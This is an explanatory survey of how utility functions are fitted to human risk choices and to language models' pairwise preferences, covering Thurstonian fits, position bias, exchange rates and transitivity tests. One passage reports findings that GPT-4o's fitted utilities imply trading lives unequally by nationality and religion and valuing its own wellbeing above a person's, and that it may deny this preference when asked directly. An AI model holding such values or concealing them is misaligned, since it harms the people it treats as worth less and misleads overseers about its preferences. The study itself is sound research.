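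Neither theory fits the averages alone. Prospect theory can't explain why linking the payoffs matters, and salience theory can't explain why the paradox survives when they are linked. Bruhin and colleagues therefore estimated a mixture model, which assumes that each person follows one of three theories. The probability of observing one person's whole set of answers is

π(EU)·f(EU) + π(PT)·f(PT) + π(ST)·f(ST)

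Here π is the share of people who follow a given theory (expected utility, prospect theory or salience theory), and f is the probability of a person's answers under that theory, allowing for random errors. The researchers chose the shares and each theory's parameters to best fit all the answers. They then assigned each person to the theory most likely to have produced that person's answers.

| Type | Share | Participants | Choices predicted correctly |
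|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 38% | 108 | 76% |
| Salience theory | 34% | 95 | 83% |
| Expected utility | 28% | 80 | 64% |

Nearly everyone fitted one theory far better than the other two, though even that theory didn't necessarily fit them well. In the expected-utility group, assuming that people always picked the lottery with the higher average payout would have predicted 61% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people in this group may have chosen carelessly rather than by expected utility. The salience group had an average δ of 0.92, which is close to 1 but low enough to produce the Allais pattern in the ticket example.

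The shares also depend on which theories the researchers include. In an earlier version, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2018) reported using salience theory to represent this family because it fitted the combined choices much better than regret theory. They also found signs of both probability weighting and dependence on the alternatives in all three groups, so the types differ in degree. McGranaghan and colleagues have since found regularities in common ratio and common consequence preferences that no prominent model explains, so even the best of the three theories may describe a person poorly.

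Stronger support for the classification comes from questions that Bruhin and colleagues did not use to fit the model. Salience theory offers an explanation for the preference reversals mentioned earlier, in which people choose the likelier prize but put a higher price on the larger one. In this account, someone pricing a lottery alone compares it with having nothing, so the prize stands out and gets extra weight, especially if it is unlikely. Someone choosing between the two lotteries gives more weight to the case in which the risky one pays nothing and the safe one pays something.

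Participants chose one lottery from each of six such pairs and later valued the lotteries separately with price lists. Those in the salience group reversed their preferences about 1.5 times as often as the others. People who only crossed out shared payoffs in the tables would have had no reason to reverse their preferences. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have produced the most reversals in the erratic expected-utility group.

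Bordalo and colleagues had tested the same idea by changing what people saw while they set a price. One lottery gave a 97% chance of $4 and the other a 31% chance of $16. People who chose the first lottery priced it at $4.60 on average and the second at $5.20 when they saw each one alone. When they could also see the other lottery, the averages were $4.30 and $4.10, so the lottery they chose had the higher price. A lottery that pays at most $4 can't be worth more than $4, so some people must have misunderstood the task, and the prices should be read with some caution.

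### Changing a third option

Linking the payoffs of two options leaves the menu unchanged. But if an option's value depends on the alternatives, changing a third option should also affect the choice between the first two. Bordalo and colleagues extend their theory to larger menus by comparing an option's payoff in each state with the average payoff of the other options in that state. In the extended theory, a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two.

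Chen, Golman and Somerville (2024), in *Menu-dependent risk attitudes*, point out that such predictions are often ambiguous, because the number of states multiplies with each added lottery. Three independent lotteries with two outcomes each already have eight. They used a simpler model, in which people compare only the upsides and the downsides of the lotteries. With the utility of nothing set at 0, a chance p of a prize z has the value

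p·g(U)·u(z) / [p·g(U) + (1−p)·g(D)]

where U is the range of top prizes in the menu, D is the range of bottom payoffs, and g increases with the range. A larger top prize anywhere in the menu draws attention to upsides and so favours riskier options.

Suppose utility equals money and a person chooses between a 50% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of a larger prize. If g(U) and g(D) are equal, she takes the riskier option only if its prize is at least $20. If raising the prize of a third lottery doubles g(U), a prize of $16.67 is enough for her to take the riskier option.

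Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a preregistered experiment. Participants chose among a safer option, a moderately risky gamble and a long shot with a poor average payout. Varying the long shot's prize did not change how likely people were to choose the moderate gamble over the safer option. The researchers describe the experiment as well powered, meaning it had a good chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for.

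If an option's upside and downside are treated as its attributes, the result counts most directly against focusing theory, in which people give more weight to attributes that vary widely across the menu. It counts against salience theory only if people simplify larger menus in the same way. Chen and colleagues also cite eye-tracking evidence that attention shifts valuations in the direction salience theory predicts, but by too little to change the overall rate of preference reversals.

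Lim and Ravaioli (2021), in *Avoiding Risk in the Lab*, did find an effect of a third option. They tested a model by Lim in which the safest option in the menu determines how cautious people are, because they accept risk more easily when they can't avoid it. Each lottery gave an even chance of two prizes. For example, a safer option, S, might pay $200 or $250 and a riskier one, R, might pay $50 or $500, although the real stakes were smaller. Fifty-five people at Columbia University each made 120 choices, some between S and R alone and others with a third option that was either safer than S or riskier than R.

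| Menu | Chose S | Chose R | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and R | 63.4% | 36.6% | – |
| With a sure amount | 62.4% | 26.7% | 10.9% |
| With an almost sure amount | 62.9% | 25.8% | 11.3% |
| With a more generous sure amount | 57.2% | 26.1% | 16.7% |
| With a more generous, almost sure amount | 56.0% | 24.2% | 19.8% |
| With a riskier lottery | 60.4% | 32.5% | 7.2% |

Counting the two safest options together, Lim and Ravaioli found that cautious choices rose from 63% to 73% when they added the sure amount. The rise was about as large with each of the other three safe options, so the effect did not require exact certainty. Adding the riskier lottery made no significant difference. This counts against a general preference for the middle option, like the one people show in price lists, because such a preference would have led more people to choose R, which was in the middle of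 that menu.

Adding the sure amount did not make S more popular, so the averages do not meet the strict test in the first section, which requires an option to become more popular after others are added. The sure amount took 10.9% of choices, almost all from R. Fixed values with random noise could in principle produce this pattern, but people who liked the sure amount best would usually have had to rank R, the riskiest option, above S. That ranking would be odd, and nearly nine in ten of those who took the sure amount had chosen S over R when they saw only those two. Values that change with the menu are a more natural explanation, although the sample was small.

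The two experiments' results are compatible because they tested different changes to the menu. Chen and colleagues varied the prize at the risky end and found no effect. Lim and Ravaioli also found no effect at the risky end, but they did find one when they added options at the safe end. However, they cite a 2012 experiment by Kroll and Vogt in which adding a riskier lottery made people less cautious.

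Chen and colleagues' result is also compatible with the effect of correlation. Someone may dismiss an unattractive long shot and then compare the remaining two options state by state. Changing the long shot's prize would not affect their choice, but correlating the other two options' payoffs could. An experiment that varied both the correlation and the third option for the same people could test this. Until then, researchers applying utilities from one menu to another have more reason to worry about a new safe option than about a larger prize on a long shot that few people want.

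## How a utility function is fitted to a language model's choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assigned each outcome a single utility, regardless of what it was compared with, and checked how many of a language model's choices those utilities could predict. In regret theory and salience theory, by contrast, the value of each option depends on its alternatives, so no fixed set of numbers can describe a person's choices.

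### From repeated questions to choice frequencies

The comparison pool contains 500 outcomes, each described in a short sentence. Some involve the model itself, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics, while others are world events, such as a US government shutdown, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each question presents two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, as observations about the state of the world. The model must reply with only the letter of the option whose implied state of the world it would prefer.

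Language models produce text by sampling from probabilities, so a model can answer A the first time and B the next. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, then swapped the positions of the two outcomes and asked ten more times, which cancels out any general liking for one of the letters. If a model chooses the kayak in nine of the first ten answers and seven of the second ten, its choice frequency for the kayak is 80%.

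### The Thurstonian fit

The next step turns these frequencies into utilities. The Thurstonian model is a random utility model with normally distributed noise, so each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ². If the utilities of two outcomes vary independently, then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

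Suppose the utility of a kayak has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.20, and the utility of a horse has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.16. The means differ by 0.6, and the variances sum to 0.36, whose square root is also 0.6, so the probability of choosing the kayak is Φ(0.6/0.6) = Φ(1), or about 84%. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would be Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed frequencies. In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise is the same for every option. Here each outcome has its own variance, so the fit can represent an outcome that the language model chooses erratically whatever the alternative.

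The experiments with people used lotteries to define the size of the gaps between utilities. For a language model, as with Bradley-Terry scores, the gaps are inferred from how consistently the model chooses one option over another. If it chooses the same option 20 times out of 20, that shows only that the gap is large compared with the noise. Estimating the gap's size requires chains of comparisons between options that are closer in utility.

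### Selecting the next pairs

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and asking about each one 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead used 2N·log₂N pairs for N outcomes, which comes to 8,965, or about 7% of the total. Each outcome then appears in about 36 pairs on average. An algorithm selects the pairs in stages:

1. Compare each outcome with two others at random, and fit a first set of utilities.
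2. Among the pairs not yet used, find those in the lowest 10% for the gap between fitted means and also in the lowest 20% for the number of comparisons their outcomes have already had. Relax these limits if too few pairs qualify.
3. Ask the model about up to 500 of these pairs, and add random ones if there are still too few.
4. Fit the utilities again and return to step 2.

The questions therefore focus on pairs of outcomes whose estimated utilities are close, and on outcomes that have been compared only a few times. Mazeika and colleagues found that this gives more accurate utilities than asking about the same number of random pairs. An optional last step takes the most confident predictions for pairs that weren't asked about, treats them as answers, and refits the utilities.

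The questions therefore depend on the model's earlier answers and on the other outcomes in the pool, so two studies that share some outcomes may use quite different questions about them.

### Evidence that the choices are coherent

Mazeika and colleagues applied the procedure to 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. Their 2025 paper lists only models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

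To see what incoherent choices would look like, the researchers also fitted utilities to a simulated chooser that picked A or B at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular option in a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |

The random chooser scores above 50% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The more frequent outcome makes up about 59% of them on average.

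Another measure is how often preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a coin toss decided each of the three preferences among three outcomes, 25% of the results would be cycles on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o is about 2.5% when converted from the logarithm they give.

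All these measures improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as an effect of scale, but their charts plot the results against scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Those scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the fit and 0.87 with the consistency of the answers. The utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another, which random error would not produce. The researchers suspect overlapping training data is the cause.

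These results are some evidence that the value a larger model places on an outcome doesn't depend heavily on the alternative. Cycles like the one in the three-ticket example are rare in the larger models. Each outcome was also compared with dozens of others, and a fixed utility could not have predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices if the values had varied widely from one comparison to the next. But every menu had exactly two options, so the data can't show how adding a third would affect the choices.

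Mazeika and colleagues also examined the internal activations of some of the open models. They entered one outcome at a time, with no alternative, and trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations, to predict the mean and variance of the outcome's utility. The probe predicted choices little better than chance in small models, but almost as accurately as the ordinary fit in larger ones. Large models therefore contain much of the information needed to predict a choice before any alternative appears, although a probe can't show that they use it when choosing.

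### Changes of wording, labels and sampling

A model might respond to superficial features of the question instead of the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues checked this in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by changing one feature at a time and refitting the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They reworded the question, for example by asking which choice the model would "select". They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. In each case, the new mean utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

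In another check, the researchers put the questions after long, unrelated extracts from software-engineering work. The mean utilities of the seven outcomes they followed hardly changed as they revealed more of this material. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99. GPT-4o's utilities were somewhat more sensitive to the number of repetitions, although going beyond ten in each order changed little.

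Telling the model whose preferences to express had a much larger effect. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. So the method can detect differences when they exist, which makes the high correlations in the other checks more informative. The result also means that the fitted utilities describe a model under particular instructions.

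The checks on wording covered only two closely related models. The outcomes are also as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact, so the correlation can remain high while outcomes in the middle change places, as long as the catastrophes stay at the bottom and the great benefits at the top. These checks used the same outcomes throughout, so they don't show whether the utilities depend on which outcomes are in the pool.

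### How exchange rates are derived

The paper's most striking results are exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one country that a model treats as equal in value to one life in another. To calculate them, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes with different quantities N of each good X and fitted their utilities in the usual way. They then drew a curve through the points for each good:

U_X(N) = a_X·ln(N) + b_X

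If the points lay too far from the curve, with a mean squared error above 0.05, they left that good out. Two quantities are equal in value where their curves reach the same height, so N_X units of X are worth

N_Y = exp( [a_X·ln(N_X) + b_X − b_Y] / a_Y )

units of Y. Suppose both curves have a slope a of 0.5, and b is 0.8 higher for X than for Y. One life in country X is then worth exp(1.6), or about 5 lives in country Y. If the difference in b were 1.15, the rate would be about 10. A shift of only 0.35 in utility therefore doubles the exchange rate. Flatter curves make the rate even more sensitive. With a slope of 0.25, the original difference of 0.8 would give a rate of about 25.

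If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the quantity and on which good we start from. Mazeika and colleagues combine the comparisons in both directions so that the rate from X to Y is always the inverse of the rate from Y to X.

Researchers inferred from fitted utility curves that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and 10 Christian lives for one atheist's. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o never made or proposed such a trade, and the researchers note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly. The exact rates depend on the assumed shape of the curve, because even a perfectly reliable ranking would only show that a rate lies between two of the quantities in the questions, or beyond the largest.

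The question's wording adds another uncertainty because it presents each outcome as news, and the value of news depends on what the model already assumes about the world. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured, which might assign little utility to news of a cure. They found little sign of distortion in practice. But news that 100 people in a country were saved from a terminal illness also implies that they were ill, which may be more surprising in one country than in another, so a model could prefer one such report without valuing the lives in it more.

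### What held-out accuracy measures

Researchers usually judge fitted utilities by how accurately they predict choices on pairs held out of the fitting. A prediction is correct if the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The researchers fitted separate utilities in four domains and held out 5% of the pairs in each (459 to 701 pairs). They then tested whether the utilities affect how well models write.

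| Domain | Outcomes in the pool | Mean held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, by religion | 168 | 0.986 |
| Animals saved, by species | 156 | 0.937 |
| People saved, by country | 150 | 0.934 |
| US political policies | 136 | 0.921 |

The mean over all 28 combinations of model and domain was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889. The fitted utilities also almost always rose with the number saved. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found therefore extends beyond the models of 2023 and 2024, although Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the most advanced models available in 2026.

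A fitted utility function can predict held-out pairs accurately only if the model's choices largely follow a single ranking. It can't have memorised the answers to those pairs, so it has to predict them from the model's other choices. Random answers would give an accuracy of about 50%, and frequent cycles would also lower it.

The score depends only on which mean is higher, so it is much stronger evidence for the order of the outcomes than for the distances between them. It also averages over easy and close pairs. Suppose 80% of the held-out pairs are easy and the fit predicts 99% of them correctly, while the other 20% are close and it predicts only 65% correctly. The overall accuracy is still 92%. In Zhou and Ackerman's religion pool, the three highest-ranked outcomes for every model saved 1,000 people and the three lowest saved one person, so many questions in such a pool mainly test whether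 the model prefers saving more people to saving fewer.

The held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes from the fitted pairs. Each outcome has usually appeared in many fitted pairs, with the same wording and in the same two-option format. An accuracy of 0.944 therefore shows that the utilities predict further answers to the same kind of question about the same pool of outcomes. It does not show whether the utilities would change in a different pool, in a menu of three or in another kind of task.

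Zhou and Ackerman also sampled at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly deterministic, while Mazeika and colleagues used 1.0. Repeating a question at temperature 0 gives little information about how strongly the model favours one option, so the newer results confirm the ranking of options better than the size of the utility gaps between them.

### Indifference and the forced choice

The format does not let a model reply that two outcomes are equally good, or that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the procedure captures indifference anyway. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They conclude that always answering A was its way of expressing indifference. Averaging over the two orders gives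 each option a frequency of 50%, the same as if the model had answered at random.

Utilities fitted with this averaging also gave clearly better predictions than utilities fitted without it, across a wide range of models. This is good evidence that a model can favor a letter and still have orderly preferences between outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the model is indifferent when it answers by letter, because averaging would also improve the fit if the model's habit of answering A hid a slight preference.

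A frequency of 50% might also mean that the model has no settled way to compare the two outcomes. Someone who is exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car, but someone who can't compare them may be just as undecided at $3,100. GPT-4o's answers at $1,000 and $10,000 can't distinguish these cases because the amounts are too far apart. Zhou and Ackerman also counted any invalid reply as half a vote for each option, so a refusal to choose would look like indifference too.

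Critics also doubt, more generally, whether the answers reflect much beyond the format of the question. A person who must tick one of two boxes may do so even if she thinks the question makes no sense, and her answer is then weak evidence of how she would act. Zhou and Ackerman similarly argue that the choices given to language models do not resemble the realistic situations in which a harmful preference would matter.

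Besides A-or-B questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended ones, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and compared the replies with utilities fitted to the possible answers. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, so their preferences carry over to some extent from single-letter answers to free text. But the questions were still hypothetical, and the replies had no consequences.

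## What repeated questioning shows about a model's preferences

A language model may answer the same question differently because its answers are sampled randomly, because it favours whichever option comes first, or because it responds to details of the wording. It may also have more than one ranking of the outcomes and use different rankings in different answers. A utility function fitted to the pooled answers treats all this variation as noise. Researchers have to change one feature of the question at a time to find out where the variation comes from.

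### When a position habit looks like indifference

If a model always gives the same letter, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues found this pattern in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude tended to answer B. The table shows how four imaginary models would choose between a kayak and a horse, using Bradley-Terry scores. In the last two rows, the kayak's score is 0.5 higher than the horse's, and in the third row, answer A also gets a bonus of 4.

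| Model | Chooses kayak when it is A | Chooses kayak when it is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers the kayak, strong pull towards A | 99% | 3% | 51% |
| Prefers the kayak, no pull | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The third model's preference for the kayak is as strong as the fourth's, but its average is almost the same as that of a model with no preference. With ten answers in each order, we could hardly distinguish the third model from the one that always answers A.

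A small improvement to one option would separate real indifference from a position habit. Suppose a model is indifferent between the two options, and adding a paddle raises the kayak's score by 1.5. Without a pull towards A, the model would choose the kayak with the paddle 82% of the time. With the pull, the average would rise only to 54%, and the paddle's value fitted from the averages would be about 0.14 units.

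The Thurstonian model gives each outcome's utility a variance because choices differ between occasions, and defenders of the fitted utilities reply that the order of the options is just one source of that variance. This is a fair reply if we only want to predict averages over both orders. But the model assumes that the noise in the two outcomes' utilities is independent, whereas a pull towards A always favours one outcome at the other's expense. The pull also isn't random for someone who asks the question once. In the third row of the table, her chance of getting the kayak is 99% or 3%, depending on how she lists the options.

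Mazeika and colleagues found that such cases become rare as models get larger. The remaining cases are close comparisons, which their algorithm is designed to select.

### Film preferences across repeats, runs and rewordings

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred. The pool of 200 films contained critics' favourites, box-office hits and films that were both. Each model made 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs, at temperature 0 and with the film order randomized. When a critically acclaimed film that had earned little was paired with a hit that critics had ignored, all eight models chose the acclaimed film more often, between 66% and 88% of the time.

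When Jee and Shaw repeated the same comparison ten times, the models gave their most common answer 95.9% to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising at temperature 0. Rankings from different runs agreed less well, with average correlations from 0.83 to 0.93. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average correlation, even though it never changed its answer in 400 repeated calls, so random sampling of answers explains little of the difference between its rankings. The more likely causes are that the runs used different pairs, because an algorithm chose them partly based on earlier answers, and that the films appeared in different orders.

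Jee and Shaw also asked the four larger models which film they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. The rankings from these two wordings and the original had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Two runs with identical wording agreed about as well, so the rewording seems to have added little variation. As a contrast, they also asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, a question about what other people would enjoy. The rankings from that question had correlations of about 0.26 to 0.31 with the others.

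The fitted scores predicted 69% to 83% of held-out comparisons. Jee and Shaw calculate that this is 82% to 90% of the best accuracy possible, given how consistently each model answered. For the model with the lowest accuracy, the best possible accuracy was at most about 84%, although every model was at least 95.9% consistent when the same question was repeated. Order effects and the algorithm's tendency to select closely matched films may each account for part of this gap.

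### The price of a hotel view

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms on behalf of a user. Each of 240 questions offered two rooms that differed in price and in features such as the view, the floor and access to the hotel club. The researchers fitted a score for each feature and divided it by the score for one Hong Kong dollar to get the model's willingness to pay for that feature. This ratio has an advantage over the raw scores because random errors in the choices shrink both scores in the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

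Several small models were unusable. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, always chose the first room. Reusens and colleagues tested three larger models by swapping the order of the two rooms in every question and asking again at temperature 0. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars before and after the swap.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 → 193 | 116 → 365 | 264 → 241 |
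| Club access | 1,874 → 1,529 | 1,349 → 1,473 | 849 → 725 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 → 1,259 | 377 → 378 | 128 → 190 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 → 1,234 | 712 → 747 | 439 → 403 |

Most of these values changed by less than a quarter, but the value of a view fell by more than half for Llama and tripled for GPT-4o. Some of this may be estimation error, because each figure comes from only 240 answers and GPT-4o's score for the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the original order.

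The fit also included a term for being the second room in the question, which measures the effect of position on the model's choice. Converted into money like the other features, Llama's preference for the first room was worth about HK$960 before the swap and HK$660 after it, more than the harbour view in either case. Gemini's was worth roughly HK$100 to HK$150. GPT-4o preferred the second room, by about HK$20 in one case and HK$130 in the other, and only the larger figure was statistically significant.

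Three paraphrases of the prompt changed Gemini's values little, GPT-4o's more and Llama's most, and some of Llama's values became negative. Gemini was again the most stable and Llama the least when Reusens and colleagues combined the rooms into new pairs. Llama's values also varied most across ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. The values at temperature 0 were fairly typical of those runs, so random sampling seems a smaller problem than wording, at least for these models.

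Longer or shorter descriptions had much larger effects. Removing the explanation that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value that all three models placed on it. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. But these edits changed the options as well as the wording, because sunsets improve a view and club access is worth less if it might not include breakfast.

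### What a single utility requires

Neither study tested whether one ranking could explain all of a model's answers once its noise is taken into account. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a chooser takes i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time. Then

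P(i over k) ≥ the larger of P(i over j) and P(j over k)

Someone who chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model the figure is about 86%, because the odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1.

Every model with one utility per option and independent, identically distributed noise meets this condition. The chooser takes i over j when i's utility plus its noise exceeds j's utility plus its noise. Because the noise has the same distribution for every option, the probability of choosing i over j depends only on the gap between their utilities. It is 50% when the gap is zero and never falls as the gap grows. If i has a higher utility than j, and j has a higher utility than k, the gap between i and k is the sum of the other two gaps, so the probability of choosing i over k is at least as high as that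 of choosing i over j or j over k.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(i over k) be at least 50% when P(i over j) and P(j over k) both are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to the chooser's majority preferences being transitive. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) calls it one of the least restrictive versions of transitivity and notes that Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian scores both imply it.

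### Testing seven models for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In each task, the models had to pick one of two items: the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, in both orders and with four wordings. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. Randomly chosen letters labelled the options.

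The researchers ranked the items by the average share of comparisons each won. For every set of three items, they measured how far the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one fell short of what the strong condition requires. Random sampling produces some shortfalls even when every answer comes from the same utility function. To estimate how many, they fitted the best non-decreasing curve from the gap in average win share to the choice probability, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the observed ones. Because the curve's shape is otherwise unrestricted, the test doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. However, it uses average win share as a stand-in for utility, which works less well when the items' utilities are widely spread.

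The observed shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then repeated the test separately for each wording and order, and still rejected the hypothesis that the model has a single utility function. The violations therefore did not come only from mixing wordings. The test is weaker evidence against position bias, because within each condition the same item in a pair always came first. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the lower-numbered item always comes first, and the first option gets a bonus of 1. The model then chooses item 1 over item 2 in 60% of cases, item 2 over item 3 in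 60%, and item 3 over item 1 in 55%. These choices form a cycle, although each item has a single utility.

The pooled test doesn't have this problem, because averaging over both orders removes the effect of a constant bonus, but it mixes the four wordings. Averaging the orders within each wording would address both explanations.

### What the rejection rules out

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no random utility model can explain the choices, but their proof covers only independent and identically distributed noise. The Thurstonian model used by Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is usually chosen over B and B over C, A is chosen over C at least as often as in either of those pairs. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 3.98. The model then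 predicts that A is chosen over B 99% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. Each outcome still has one fixed mean utility, and the majority choice in each pair is the outcome with the higher mean.

Noise can also be correlated between options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a general random utility model in which the utilities of all the options may vary together. A set of choice probabilities fits this model if and only if some mixture of complete rankings could have produced it. A chooser with several orderings therefore also fits the model, and Chawla and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

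### Estimating the number of orderings

Their own explanation is that a model's training material came from many people with incompatible values, so its answers resemble votes by people who each have a consistent ranking. In their mixture model, the language model picks ranking k with probability πₖ for each answer. It then tosses a coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry scores sₖ for that ranking:

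P(i over j) = sum over k of πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × Pₖ(i over j)]

where Pₖ(i over j) is the Bradley-Terry probability under ranking k.

The fit allows up to five rankings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 when one ranking has all the weight and 5 when five rankings share it equally. For the human Moral Machine data, they estimated weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give an effective number of 2.57. The ranking with the largest weight favours children and pregnant women, and the second favours doctors, executives and others of high status.

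The table gives the effective number of rankings for each language model. The number in brackets is the median excess shortfall, in percentage points, in the test with fixed wording and order. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
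| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97* (–) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.02) |

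In eight cases, the mixture model found only one ranking even though the test had rejected a single utility. These include OLMo's answers about half-lives, which had one of the largest excess shortfalls in the table. Multiple rankings can't explain these cases, at least not in a form this model can detect.

The larger numbers are also uncertain. Four of the 28 fits failed the researchers' convergence checks, including the two that gave the lowest and highest values reported for jokes, 1.64 and 3.49. Figures such as 4.89 are close to the maximum the fit allows. When Chawla and colleagues simulated data with known rankings, the fit recovered them less accurately when there were five, especially if they were similar, and failed when most answers were random. Because the fit pooled all four wordings, some of the estimated rankings may correspond to different wordings.

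Pairwise answers also give limited information about rankings. A model that follows A > B > C half the time and the reverse order the other half would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, as would a model that chooses at random. The fitted rankings therefore depend partly on the assumed Bradley-Terry form and the researchers' prior assumptions.

Predicting held-out pairs is a more direct test. The mixture model matched or beat a single Bradley-Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing for populations and jokes, even though OLMo's 4.86 for populations is among the highest estimates in the table. The comparison did not include a Thurstonian model with unequal variances, which might have predicted some of the same choices with one ranking.

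Several rankings may not reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its estimated rankings and forty-first in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular cities. The moral rankings they estimated could be a similar mixture of confusions, and they acknowledge that no evidence outside the fit has confirmed those rankings. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

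### Why cycles can be rare when a single utility fails

These violations are compatible with the low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models, because a cycle is a failure of weak transitivity, and choices can violate the strong condition without forming one. Suppose a model follows A > B > C in 60% of its answers and C > A > B in the other 40%. It chooses A over B every time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. The majority choices give the ranking A > B > C with no cycle, but the strong condition requires the model to choose A over C every time.

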